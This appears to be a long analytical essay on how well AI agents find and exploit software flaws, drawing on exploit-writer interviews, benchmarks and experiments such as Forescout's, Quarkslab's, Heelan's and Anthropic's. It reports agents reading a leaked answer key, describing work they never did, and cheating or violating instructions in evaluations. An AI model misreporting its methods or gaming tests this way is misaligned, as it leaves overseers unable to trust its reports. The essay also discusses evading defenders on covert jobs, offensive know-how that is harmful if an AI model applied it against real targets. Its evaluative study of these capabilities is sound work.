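Interviews with exploit writers give some idea of why failed attempts go unrecorded. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. One said that for him "only the code counts". Another accepted an exploit as a proof of concept only if anyone could run it and get the same result. By these standards, a good exploit does not record the approaches that failed, so a model that reads thousands of them will learn mostly what worked.

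Trajectories are better records of failure, because an agent's harness can log every dead end with almost no extra effort. Zhuo and colleagues discarded the failed runs, but other researchers could keep them. They would then have to decide what to learn from each failure, because a log shows that an attempt didn't work but not whether the lead was hopeless or the agent pursued it badly.

Reinforcement learning compares a model's failed attempts with its successful ones, so it can learn from failures without anyone writing them down. But because these failures are the model's own, a model that often fails at one kind of exploit may learn to avoid leads that a more capable tester would rightly pursue. It would have to unlearn this as it improves.

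A playbook could also record failures if experts were willing to list the leads they regret pursuing. This knowledge is relational in Collins's sense, and a tester could dictate a fair amount of it in an afternoon. Testers have had little reason to do so, because few human readers want a long account of what did not work.

### Secrets kept for money or safety

Practitioners often claim that much technique is undocumented. Al Alsadi and colleagues asked 16 people why they publish, delay or withhold their exploits, but did not measure how much goes undocumented. The participants, all men, came from five continents and included penetration testers, independent researchers and company founders.

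Money was one motive. One participant had sold exploits, though he now reports the flaws he finds. He also kept a flaw in Facebook's chat feature secret and used it for about two months, until the company fixed it.

Participants raised safety more often. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used an exploit within 22 minutes of its publication. One participant said that a full exploit he had helped write ended up in the wrong hands and affected several organisations, after which he distanced himself from such work. Others feared legal action or damage to their reputation. One rarely gave vendors his working code because he had heard of submissions appearing online a few days later, and another burned out.

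Many of these secrets are temporary. One participant publishes his most complete exploits after a year or two, and another waits until users have had months to install the patch. Vendors can also provoke publication by ignoring reports. One participant put his code on the web after Microsoft ignored his report, and he said a patch followed three days later. Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that vendors' responsiveness is the main influence on what people disclose. Sixteen interviews can show that responsiveness matters, but they are a weak basis for ranking it above all other influences.

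A model trained a few years later can therefore read much of what was once secret. The flaw itself may be of little use by then, but the technique may still work elsewhere. Vendors' patches also reveal flaws earlier. One participant described comparing the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw the vendor had quietly fixed. Researchers can turn these pairs of versions into practice tasks for an agent, even if the discoverer never publishes.

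Reinforcement learning could recover some secret techniques without help from the people who keep them. An agent may find a technique independently if it can practise on software where the technique works and a checker can confirm that it worked. A security company could also give its private notes to its own agents as a playbook, but only those agents would gain the knowledge.

The study probably understates how much people withhold. The researchers recruited largely through professional networks and acknowledge that this may have favoured communicative developers, while those most worried about privacy may have declined. The study also deals mainly with finished exploits. If all 16 participants had published everything they had written, readers would have more code but still wouldn't know why the developers had looked where they did.

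### Knowledge of one target

Training on public data can't teach a model that the veterinary company's programmers check permissions too late, because almost nobody knows it and the company has good reason to keep it secret. An agent can learn such things only at run time, from the customer's documents, from notes on earlier jobs, or by exploring the system as Ines did. A harness that stored notes between engagements would give an agent some of the advantage of a tester who returns to the same client every year. In principle, the owner of a large system could also let an agent practise on a copy for weeks, though that would be excessive for a seven-day test.

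How much this limits models depends on how much targets differ. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) think that many targets are alike and give this as one reason models do so well.

### Is penetration testing mostly pattern matching?

Happe and Cito start from their own earlier interviews, in which testers described applying what they had learned from competitions, programming and previous jobs. Happe and Cito call this pattern matching. At the simplest level, a tester finds a program's version number and looks it up in a list of known flaws. At a higher level, a tester who finds one outdated way of handling passwords on a company network assumes the rest of the network is equally old and tries attacks from that period.

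Some researchers argue that language models should be well suited to penetration testing because they are very good at matching patterns and their training text includes many blog posts and competition walk-throughs. Pattern matching only works if targets resemble one another. According to industry figures the researchers cite, over 90% of the thousand largest companies manage their users with the same Microsoft product, Active Directory.

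Happe and Cito present this as speculation, based partly on one author's 13 years as a professional tester. They apply it only to people who test networks and web applications, not to researchers who look for new kinds of flaws.

The first difficulty is that "pattern matching" covers too much. It can mean looking up a version number, which a short script can do, or guessing the age of a whole network from one clue, an inference that may be wrong and that a good tester will check. If every use of past experience counts as pattern matching, the claim is true of penetration testing, but equally true of medicine and plumbing. If the term has a narrower meaning, the claim leaves out deductions such as the one Ines made on her third day.

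Similarity between targets also both helps and hinders. Happe and Cito concede that web applications vary more than company networks, though those built on the same framework often share weaknesses. But a shared framework can remove the most recognisable flaws, as it has with many injection flaws, and leave those in each application's own rules.

There is some experimental support. Happe and Cito cite AutoPenBench, a 2024 set of hacking exercises on which agents succeeded when blog posts and walk-throughs described similar tasks. We would expect this if models rely on matching, and it suggests that they will do worse where nobody has published anything similar. Happe and Cito also argue that walk-throughs suit models because they resemble the trajectories used in training, although the resemblance is only partial because walk-throughs tend to leave out the dead ends.

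Happe and Cito report that the same agent often found different flaws when run again on the same test network. This is at most weak evidence against their explanation, because people who rely on pattern recognition are inconsistent too, as Goldberg's clinicians were. The agents' success doesn't strongly support it either, since an agent that reasoned its way to each flaw would also succeed.

The argument is most convincing for the routine part of testing company networks, where targets are similar and much has been published, and weakest for flaws in business logic.

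### When intuition deserves trust

Expert intuition may not always be worth copying. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire chief, spent his studying how they go right. When the two compared their views, they found that they agreed about most things, including that skilled intuition is recognition, as in Klein's model of the firefighters.

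Intuition is reliable only when two conditions hold. The environment must have regular cues, so that similar signs tend to mean similar things, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* says this requires immediate and accurate feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would do well in officer training, but the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

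Crashes meet the conditions fairly well. Memory errors of the same type leave similar traces, and a researcher who thinks a crash is exploitable can confirm it by writing a working exploit. She gets much worse feedback on the crashes she dismisses, because she will usually hear no more about them unless somebody else publishes an exploit.

The cues for business-logic flaws are less regular. A page that shows one clinic's records to another may be a serious flaw, or the company may have built it for emergencies. Ines sees at once what the page does, but the customer has to tell her whether it should. If she misses such a flaw, years may pass before anyone notices, and she is unlikely to hear about it.

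Feedback is probably worst for stealth. When nothing happens after a red team's intrusion, the defenders may have missed it or may be watching quietly. Happe and Cito add that defenders adapt to the attacks they see, so a method that went unnoticed last year may set off an alarm today. A thorough discussion with the defenders after an exercise would provide accurate feedback, though weeks late. Testers who have never had one may hold strong opinions about what goes unnoticed with little evidence for them.

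Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. Similarly, a tester who suspects that a server is fragile may probe it so hard that it fails, then conclude that she is good at spotting fragile servers.

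So one hacker can have excellent intuition about crashes and poor intuition about stealth. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. They still disagree about how much to trust experts in general. In an interview with *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman said he would be wary of experts' intuition except about things they had dealt with often.

Like human learning, reinforcement learning needs an environment where similar actions have similar results, and it needs feedback, which the checker has to provide. Crashes should therefore be as good for training agents as they are for training people, and stealth should be hard for both to learn. But agents can have an advantage in practice targets, because the designers know where they planted every flaw, including those in functions the agent never opened. The designers could score the agent's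 choices of where to look and which leads to drop, which is feedback that Ines has never had. Whether the lessons would carry over to real software depends on whether designers plant flaws where real programmers leave them.

### Search as a substitute for judgment

An agent may be able to do without some of this judgment if attempts are inexpensive. Suppose 4 of a program's 2,000 files each contain one flaw. An expert studies 40 files she has chosen and finds 2 of the flaws. Forty files picked at random would contain 0.08 flaws on average, so her choice is at least 25 times better than chance.

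An agent with no idea where to look goes over every file three times, with a 20% chance of noticing each flaw on each pass. The chance of missing a given flaw all three times is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the agent has about a 49% chance of finding it. With four flaws, it finds 1.95 on average, almost exactly as many as the expert.

The agent needed 150 times as many inspections as she did (6,000 versus 40), so it is cheaper if each of its inspections costs less than 1/150 as much as one of hers.

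The result depends on the passes being independent. If the agent instead notices the same one in five flaws every time and never the others, the second and third passes add nothing, and it finds 0.8 flaws on average. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Repetition helped a great deal with at least one flaw. Happe and Cito describe a researcher who ran the same prompt 100 times on part of the Linux kernel, and 8 of the runs identified a previously unknown flaw.

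False alarms can also add to the expert's work. If the agent wrongly reports a flaw on 1% of its passes over files that have none, it will produce about 60 false reports along with two or three true ones. This is a minor nuisance when a checker can confirm a crash automatically. But somebody has to read every report about business logic, and the expert may end up studying more reports than the 40 files she would have chosen herself.

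Nobody can detect an agent reading source code on its own machine, but attempts on a live system can be discovered. If each attempt carries an independent 1% risk of discovery, the chance that 40 attempts all go unnoticed is 0.99^40, or about 67%.

| Approach | Attempts | Flaws found on average, if nobody intervenes | Chance that no attempt is noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who chooses 40 places | 40 | 2 | 67% |
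| Agent that tries every place three times | 6,000 | 1.95 | Practically zero |
| Agent that tries 40 places at random, once each | 40 | 0.016 | 67% |

This hardly matters in an ordinary penetration test, because the customer knows the tester is there, but it may decide the outcome for a red team or a criminal. Happe and Cito make the same point about unreliable agents, noting that the obvious remedy is to run them again, but that the repetition may expose them on a covert job. An agent limited to 40 random attempts would find a flaw in roughly one job out of 60.

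## Controlled tests: do models recognise known bugs or reason about new ones?

Researchers vary what a model could have seen before to tell whether it remembered a flaw, worked the flaw out from the code or tried inputs until something broke. They either disguise a known flaw or use one that nobody has published.

### One famous flaw in four forms

In 2026 the security researcher Iozzo gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, one famous flaw in four forms. In three of them the model recognised the flaw and finished in under four minutes. In the fourth, a tool had obfuscated the program, making it very hard to read without changing what it does. The model did not recognise the flaw in this form, but found it in about 45 minutes by trying inputs.

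So Opus 4.6 found at least one flaw without knowing which flaw it was looking at. It is harder to say how much recognition helped with the other three forms, because obfuscation disguises the flaw and also makes the rest of the program harder to follow. When Elastic, a security company, tested Opus 4.6 on a puzzle program protected by the same obfuscator, heavy obfuscation made the analysis much slower and more expensive. It would also slow down a human expert, even one who knew the flaw well. To separate the two effects, someone could give the model an obscure flaw of similar difficulty in readable code. If that also took only four minutes, recognition probably saved the model little time.

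In some of Iozzo's runs, the model did not execute the program. A model that cannot try inputs can rely only on its memory and its reading of the code, so such runs help distinguish reasoning from trial and error.

Trial and error can replace some skills and still depend on others. Provos, whose harness Iozzo used, describes in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* how he had Opus 4.6 reproduce an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. With some manual steering, the model wrote a small program that tested one function in isolation, swept through the possible inputs in seconds and found the exact trigger among 4.3 billion numbers. The trigger lay where a number changes from positive to negative, which is one of the first places an experienced tester would look, and the sweep made that knowledge unnecessary. But someone first had to decide that this function was worth sweeping, and Provos's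 steering may have contributed to that decision.

Iozzo cautions that n = 1. A single case can show that a model is able to do something, but not how often it would succeed with other flaws or whether a second attempt at the same flaw would have the same result.

### Invented accounts of method

Opus 4.6 also gave Iozzo a made-up account of its method, then withdrew it. Researchers therefore can't rely on simply asking a model how it solved a problem.

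The same thing happened in Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*. Quarkslab, a security company that works on software protection, gave agents a series of increasingly obfuscated programs and asked them to recover hidden text strings. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and the later ones used Opus 5. In one session, the researchers had left the answer key in the agent's workspace. The agent read the key, returned the correct strings and described in detail a decryption it had never carried out.

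In other sessions the agent did real work and then misdescribed it. It presented several scripts as recovering the text by emulation (running the program's code on a simulated processor), but they contained no emulator and only printed the answer. The transcript showed better reasoning than the method the agent claimed to have used. The agent had copied a formula out of the program, checked whether the result depended on one of the inputs, and found that it didn't, so the formula reduced to a constant.

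So a model's invented account can hide reasoning as well as cheating. A retraction is not much more reliable. Quarkslab's agent conceded as soon as the researchers challenged it, but a model that tends to agree with whoever questions it might withdraw a true account just as readily. The researchers could settle both of Quarkslab's cases because they had the transcript, a record that interviewers who study hackers usually lack.

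Similar shortcuts turn up in formal evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the company Irregular. A recent Chinese model violated its instructions in one evaluation and succeeded at multistage attacks in another. A score combining the two kinds of run would be hard to interpret.

Recognition also misled one of Quarkslab's agents, which took "sh2" in a file name for a Hitachi processor from the 1990s and spent some time searching for code that would decode that processor's instructions. The researchers had meant "string hider, version 2". Experts make this kind of mistake too, though an expert might have asked sooner why a 1990s processor would matter to a program built for a modern one.

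### Renamed variables

Changing only the names in a program disguises it less than obfuscation does. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) took five programs from SEED Labs, a public set of security exercises, and replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless numbered ones, leaving the flaws intact. They asked five models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write exploits for both versions of each program. A second model criticised each attempt and suggested improvements, for up to 15 rounds.

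Some models succeeded on two of the original programs, but none succeeded on any of the renamed ones. Dolphin Mistral, a small model, did best on the originals but made far more mistakes after the renaming, so Jin and colleagues suspected that its training data included SEED Labs material.

They also consider that names may matter in their own right. A person or a model can infer what a piece of memory is for when the variable is called "buffer". Removing the names would therefore make the task harder even for a model that had never seen the exercises, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of no longer recognising them. Replacing the names with different but equally informative ones would have been a better test.

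The models also made informative mistakes with race conditions, flaws that an attacker can exploit only by getting two operations to overlap at the right moment. In one exercise, 60% of attempts did not repeat the attack, although a single try would probably fail. In another, 60% of attempts included the standard safeguards that programmers use to prevent races, which made the attack impossible. Jin and colleagues speculate that the models knew what such an attack looks like but had not connected it to the mechanism. This would explain the safeguards well, since a model imitating good code would include them.

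These models are now obsolete, and Jin and colleagues noted at the time that newer reasoning models might do better. Their set-up also only let two models exchange text, so the models could not try inputs, as Opus 4.6 did to solve Iozzo's obfuscated program. The difference between no successes in 2025 and one in 2026 may therefore be due as much to the tools as to the models.

### The same four tasks, a year apart

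Forescout, a company that sells security products, ran a broader test between February and April 2025. It gathered 56 models, but 12 were abandoned or unavailable for proper testing. It tested the rest on four tasks from public datasets and hacking games. Two tasks required identifying a flaw in about 350 lines of code, and the other two required helping to write an exploit. The failure rates were 48% and 55% for identifying flaws, and 66% and 93% for exploits.

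Even the three models that completed the hardest task needed help from the testers, who interpreted error messages, steered them away from bad reasoning and extended their debugging code. In one task the testers had to make models drop a technique that works only if the program calls the same function more than once, which this program never did.

In 2026 Forescout repeated the four tasks with eight newer models. It gave each model a command line and a simple prompt that an inexperienced attacker might write, then let it work alone. All eight identified both flaws and four produced the easier exploit, but only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, produced both exploits.

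Two of the failures are poor measures of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused to write exploits. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the harder exploit than its predecessor, but the predecessor had worked with a human partner. Forescout observed that the newer model sometimes made a small typo in a command, focused on fixing it and abandoned its plan. A person watching would have corrected the typo in a few seconds.

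The scores are weak evidence of reasoning because the tasks were public in both years and Forescout did not disguise them, so any of the models might have read solutions. The improvement is a little more informative, because the older models could also have read about these tasks and many still failed. But Forescout changed the working arrangement along with the models. The newer models probably benefited from being able to run and debug their own attempts, though having nobody to correct them probably lowered their scores.

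### A remembered flaw and a new one in the same software

Forescout's other experiment in 2026 is more useful because the same test included flaws that models could have read about and at least one that they couldn't have. It used OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages on many public wireless networks. Forescout's researchers had analysed version 9.10.0 by hand some years earlier and published several flaws. For the experiment, they removed some of the easier ones and asked each model five times to find only critical flaws that would let an attacker run code.

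| Model | Runs that found such a flaw | Runs with false reports | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 (each) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In two of its three successful runs, Opus 4.6 found a buffer overflow that Forescout had published in 2023. Gemini and DeepSeek found it too. All three models placed it in the heap, whereas Forescout's analysis had placed it in the stack, a separate area of the program's memory. The public notice mentions the heap when describing later versions. Forescout suggests that this wording may explain the discrepancy, which seems likely. Models working independently from the code should all reach the correct answer but have less reason to make the same mistake, so a shared mistake is better evidence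 that they had read the same text than a shared correct answer would be.

Opus 4.6 also made mistakes because of what it remembered. In both of its failed runs, it reported a flaw that did not exist and labelled it with the catalogue number of the 2023 overflow.

In its remaining run, the model found a flaw that lets an attacker run operating system commands. No notice described it, no other model found it, and Forescout's researchers had missed it in their manual analysis, so the model can't have remembered this particular flaw. It may still have recognised the bug class, because passing unchecked input to the operating system is one of the oldest security problems and public code contains many examples. Although it happened in only one of five runs, this success resembles expertise more closely than the rediscoveries do, because recognising a bug class in unfamiliar code is a large part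 of what experts do.

Of the 40 runs, 28 ended in a false report, which shows how much judgment the models lacked. Forescout counted a model as successful if any of its five runs succeeded, which is reasonable for people who already know the answer. Someone without Forescout's earlier analysis would have received three false reports, one correct report and one assurance that the software was safe from Gemini's five runs, with no indication of which to believe.

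Forescout searched the latest version of OpenNDS with RAPTOR, a harness in which conventional scanners flag suspicious code and agents review the results. The scanners and agents produced 72 alerts. RAPTOR discarded 66 of them as false, and another agent, which could test its ideas on a running copy, discarded four of the remaining six. The last two were real and previously unknown flaws. The search was mostly directed by a scanner, with the agents filtering the results. Forescout describes how it checked the six alerts that RAPTOR kept, but a real flaw among the 66 could have been missed, just as one could among the leads that Ines abandons. RAPTOR missed the command flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a plain prompt, because the scanners could not follow data between two programming languages.

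### When a flaw is public but the model misses it

If models mainly recognised flaws from their training text, they should do well on publicly disclosed flaws. ZeroPath, which sells vulnerability-finding tools, tested Opus 4.6 on 435 functions from real software with known flaws. The model found between 25.1% and 28.5% of the flaws across four combinations of prompts and tools. It also made at least one report that may have been false on up to 60% of the functions, though a more structured way of reasoning lowered this to about 40%.

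ZeroPath benefits if a general-purpose model looks unreliable, and some flaws are hard to see in one function because the mistake lies in how the rest of the program uses it. Still, the result suggests that models need more than a public notice to recognise a flaw. Famous flaws have many detailed write-ups, while an ordinary one may have only a two-sentence notice that doesn't quote the code. Iozzo's three quick successes may therefore be better evidence about famous flaws than about known flaws in general.

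The results also varied widely between attempts, so repeated passes would probably find more of the flaws and produce more false reports.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on newly planted backdoors, or secret ways into a program, so the models could not have read about them. The backdoors were hidden in large compiled programs, and the agents had a tool for analysing these without the source code. Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate, at 49%. An agent can't read 40 megabytes of machine code line by line within an ordinary budget, so it has to choose where to look. This makes the test one of the few that come close to the first of Ines's problems. If the original program is well known, however, the agent might notice what doesn't belong. That would be a kind of recognition, though a useful one that experts share. A deliberate backdoor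 may also stand out more than an accidental bug.

### Exploits for an unpublished flaw

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) tested exploit development on a previously unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a compact JavaScript interpreter. An agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the flaw. He asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for it in six scenarios with different defences, restrictions and goals. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two.

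The agents had no earlier exploit to copy, so they had to work out how to read and change the interpreter's memory by studying its source code, using a debugger, and proceeding by trial and error. According to heise online's *AI and Security*, Heelan gave them no instructions or assistance during the work, verified the results rigorously, and caught one of the models trying to cheat.

Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, so ten cost about $300 at most. Most challenges took less than an hour. In the hardest, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a specific file on a system with several layers of modern protection, and Heelan had removed all file access from the interpreter it was using. It succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50,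 but Heelan was running four agents at once, so he puts the true cost nearer to $150.

The agents could not have memorised an unpublished flaw, but they may have read a great deal about how JavaScript interpreters work and how attackers get around standard defences. Heelan points out that none of the exploits broke a defence in a new way. The agents used known gaps, as human exploit developers normally do, and combined them in a new way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models can apply general knowledge to a flaw they have never seen, but weaker evidence that they can invent techniques.

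The hardest challenge might be an exception. Heelan had not seen GPT-5.2's approach and could not find it described online, but he suspects that professional exploit developers and CTF players know it and haven't written it down. If so, the agent found on its own what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge, something experts know but leave unsaid. The approach may also appear in a text that the model was trained on but Heelan did not find. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but this is the kind of result we would expect if models can recover unwritten techniques by practising against a reliable checker.

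The successes also don't show whether the agents had good judgment or were just persistent, since an agent can make many poor choices in 50 million tokens and still succeed. Heelan published the raw data, so other researchers could check which approaches the agents tried and when they dropped them.

### What it takes to buy results with compute

Heelan concludes that in many parts of hacking, an organisation will soon be limited by how many tokens it can spend rather than how many hackers it employs. He calls this industrialisation and sets two conditions for it.

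An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, in a suitable environment and with suitable tools. Heelan adds that the model needs enough basic ability to react to what it learns and make sensible decisions that move the search forward. On this view, spending can make up for limited judgment but not for a complete lack of it, because an agent that learns nothing from its failures will keep repeating them.

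There must also be an accurate, fast and automatic way to verify a solution. Exploits suit this very well. For example, QuickJS normally can't open a network connection, so if one appears after the agent runs its exploit, the exploit worked. Reports about business logic don't suit automatic verification because a person has to judge them.

The argument is less certain for tasks where the search must happen on the live target, because one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says these tasks include breaking in, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data, and that his experiments are less informative about them.

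He suggests watching a legal occupation, site reliability engineering. These engineers keep large computer systems running, and they also risk making mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the main database. If companies successfully sell agents that do this job with general-purpose models, he thinks those models could probably automate many tasks inside a hostile network. The comparison is imperfect because the systems engineers work on aren't usually designed to deceive them, but the public could at least see this kind of evidence.

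Heelan's own evidence that spending more produces results is somewhat indirect. As the challenges got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, until he reached his budget limit. This shows that harder problems cost more to solve. A more direct test would vary the budget on the same problem and measure whether the success rate keeps rising or levels off.

He also argues that CTFs, artificial exercises and old flaws reveal little about whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. He would like AI companies to report how many billion tokens they used on a target such as Firefox and how many exploits resulted, even if there were none. QuickJS has only about a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and he cautions that nobody can be sure the results carry over until someone tests models on those larger targets with enough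 tokens.

### Exploits for Firefox and Chrome

Anthropic supplied part of the missing evidence within months. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. When Anthropic asked the model to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times.

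The comparison isolates skill at exploiting flaws fairly well. Both models started from the same flaws, so neither needed to know where to look for bugs. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself, so being able to find flaws evidently doesn't make a model able to exploit them. Persistence doesn't explain the gap either, because if the two models had similar numbers of attempts, Opus 4.6 would have needed about 90 times as many as it got to match the newer model's total.

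Memory is harder to rule out. Mozilla's repairs were public, and if Mythos Preview's training text was recent enough to include them, they may have helped the model understand the flaws, though it would still have had to write the exploits. The total also counts successful attempts rather than distinct flaws, so repeated exploits of a few flaws might account for much of it. The exploits were for the JavaScript engine's shell, a small program that runs the engine without the rest of the browser and its defences.

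Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was that it could both turn flaws into basic capabilities, such as changing a piece of memory, and combine those capabilities into a complete attack. Combining them requires planning, because a capability that looks useful may not help complete the attack. The number of finished exploits partly reflects this ability, but it doesn't show whether the model planned well or recovered from many bad plans.

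By September 2026, a model that anyone could download had nearly matched Mythos Preview on one such test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with that model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). Two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck.

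Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from an internal test in which the model must take full control of a compiled program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for two other downloadable models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor had no successes either. Solutions to an internal test are less likely to be in training data than exploits for well-known Chrome flaws. That might be one reason the scores are lower, but the tasks may just be harder.

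Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation, so it has reason to portray the freely available GLM-5.3 as dangerous, while Z.ai has reason to portray its own model as capable. Since both companies benefit if GLM-5.3 looks powerful, Z.ai's less flattering results are more credible. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai compared the model with Anthropic's later Mythos 5. The two were nearly level on CyberGym, a test of detecting flaws, at 84.5% and 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was well behind on exploits, completing 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours against 247 for Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 showed a similar but larger gap between finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox.

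In a further Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and combined the two flaws into an exploit for a particular type of processor. Kumari reports that this took the model eight hours, cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and required 20 minutes of human attention. Because people supplied the information about the flaws, the test mainly concerns the use of knowledge that is already written down. The model's contribution also depends on how the person spent those 20 minutes. Restarting a stalled program takes no expertise, but telling an agent that its approach is hopeless can take a lot, even if the message is only one sentence.

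## What agents' run logs show about dropping leads and reading targets

An agent that finds the flag may have dropped its bad leads early or tried everything. Its run log can show which, and researchers can read the log line by line, which they can't do with Ines's week. The commands in the log are better evidence than the agent's stated reasons for them, because agents sometimes invent reasons, as Quarkslab's did.

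### Telling a short path from a long one

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read 200 failed attempts, 40 from each of five harnesses. One was PentestGPT, the task-tree harness that Deng and Liu had helped build. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The agents attempted 104 short web challenges, 13 practice machines and GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines.

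Two researchers sorted the failures separately and then settled their disagreements. In 42% of the failures, which Deng and colleagues call capability gaps, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or got a command wrong, often after describing the right attack. In the other 58%, which they call complexity barriers, the agent's earlier commands showed that it had the tools and knowledge it needed. Some of these agents failed because they forgot passwords they had found earlier. Others committed to one path before looking around, or kept looking around and never attacked.

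Agents lost track of what they were doing more often on longer tasks. Better tools would fix 68% of the failures on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps. On the company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agent had.

Deng and colleagues trace the complexity barriers to the agents' inability to judge, mid-task, whether a path would take three more steps or thirty. Ines had the same problem with the search box. The researchers write that human testers handle it through intuition built from experience, but they did not test any humans, and the expert interviews contain little evidence about how well testers judge when to quit. The diagnosis also fits some failures poorly, such as an agent forgetting a password, which is a memory problem more than a failure to estimate difficulty.

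Their remedy is a new harness, PentestGPT v2, which calculates a difficulty score between 0 and 1 for each lead:

Difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled against the other open leads. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for a working exploit or password. C is the share of the model's context (the text it can process at once) that is in use, and S is the success rate on this lead so far. If the score is below 0.3, the agent attacks; if it is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information; in between, the model decides. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the harness drops the lead.

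Suppose an agent has tried Ines's search box three times without success. It expects this lead to take longer than any other, so H is 1, and it is only speculating that a flaw exists, so E is 0.3. The harness smooths the success rate, typically by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes S one in five, or 0.2. With the context 20% full, the score is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.71, and the agent keeps the lead. With the context 70% full and everything else the same, the score is 0.81, and the agent drops the lead.

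This makes some sense, because models reason worse as their context fills up. The harness is also meant to keep the context below about 40% full, so the case should be uncommon. Still, it resembles the experience of the tester who told Happe and Cito that his motivation fell after three or four days. In both cases, the decision depends on the searcher's state as well as on the quality of the lead.

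With difficulty estimates, the rate of complexity barriers fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps did not change. The two rates no longer add up to 100%, so the 27% is presumably a share of the original failures. If so, the estimates removed a little over half of the cases in which agents had lost their way.

The complete harness solved 91% of the web challenges with Claude Opus 4.5, against 61% for the best older harness. However, it also had better tools and a separate memory. Deng and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

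| Harness | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Company machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and a new search method as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The difficulty scores and the search method were introduced together, so these results can't separate their effects. The two together accounted for one more company machine, and the memory accounted for another.

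The logs show that the new version of PentestGPT dropped leads sooner than the original. On the practice machines, the original followed a lead for an average of 12.4 steps before trying another, compared with 5.1 for the new version. On one machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a scrambled password and never looked at anything else. The new version gave up on cracking sooner and looked up the password's odd format in its library of documentation. This helped because the library described a way around the login.

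PentestGPT v2 took over every practice machine but one, and it failed there because it gave up on the right lead. The way in was through a game's custom protocol, which had no public documentation. The agent identified the right service but dropped it after three tries. Deng and colleagues concede that the score cannot distinguish a hopeless lead from a new kind of problem, because both produce repeated failures and long estimates. The same weakness probably lost it points in a 2025 hacking contest, which used new machines with no published solutions. It took over all eight of the easy and medium machines but neither of the two in the hardest category.

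A four-term formula can capture a useful part of the skill of knowing when to drop a lead, and that part is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. The formula does not cover cases where an expert would persist despite several failures because something about the target interests her.

### Agents that attack the right bug and fail

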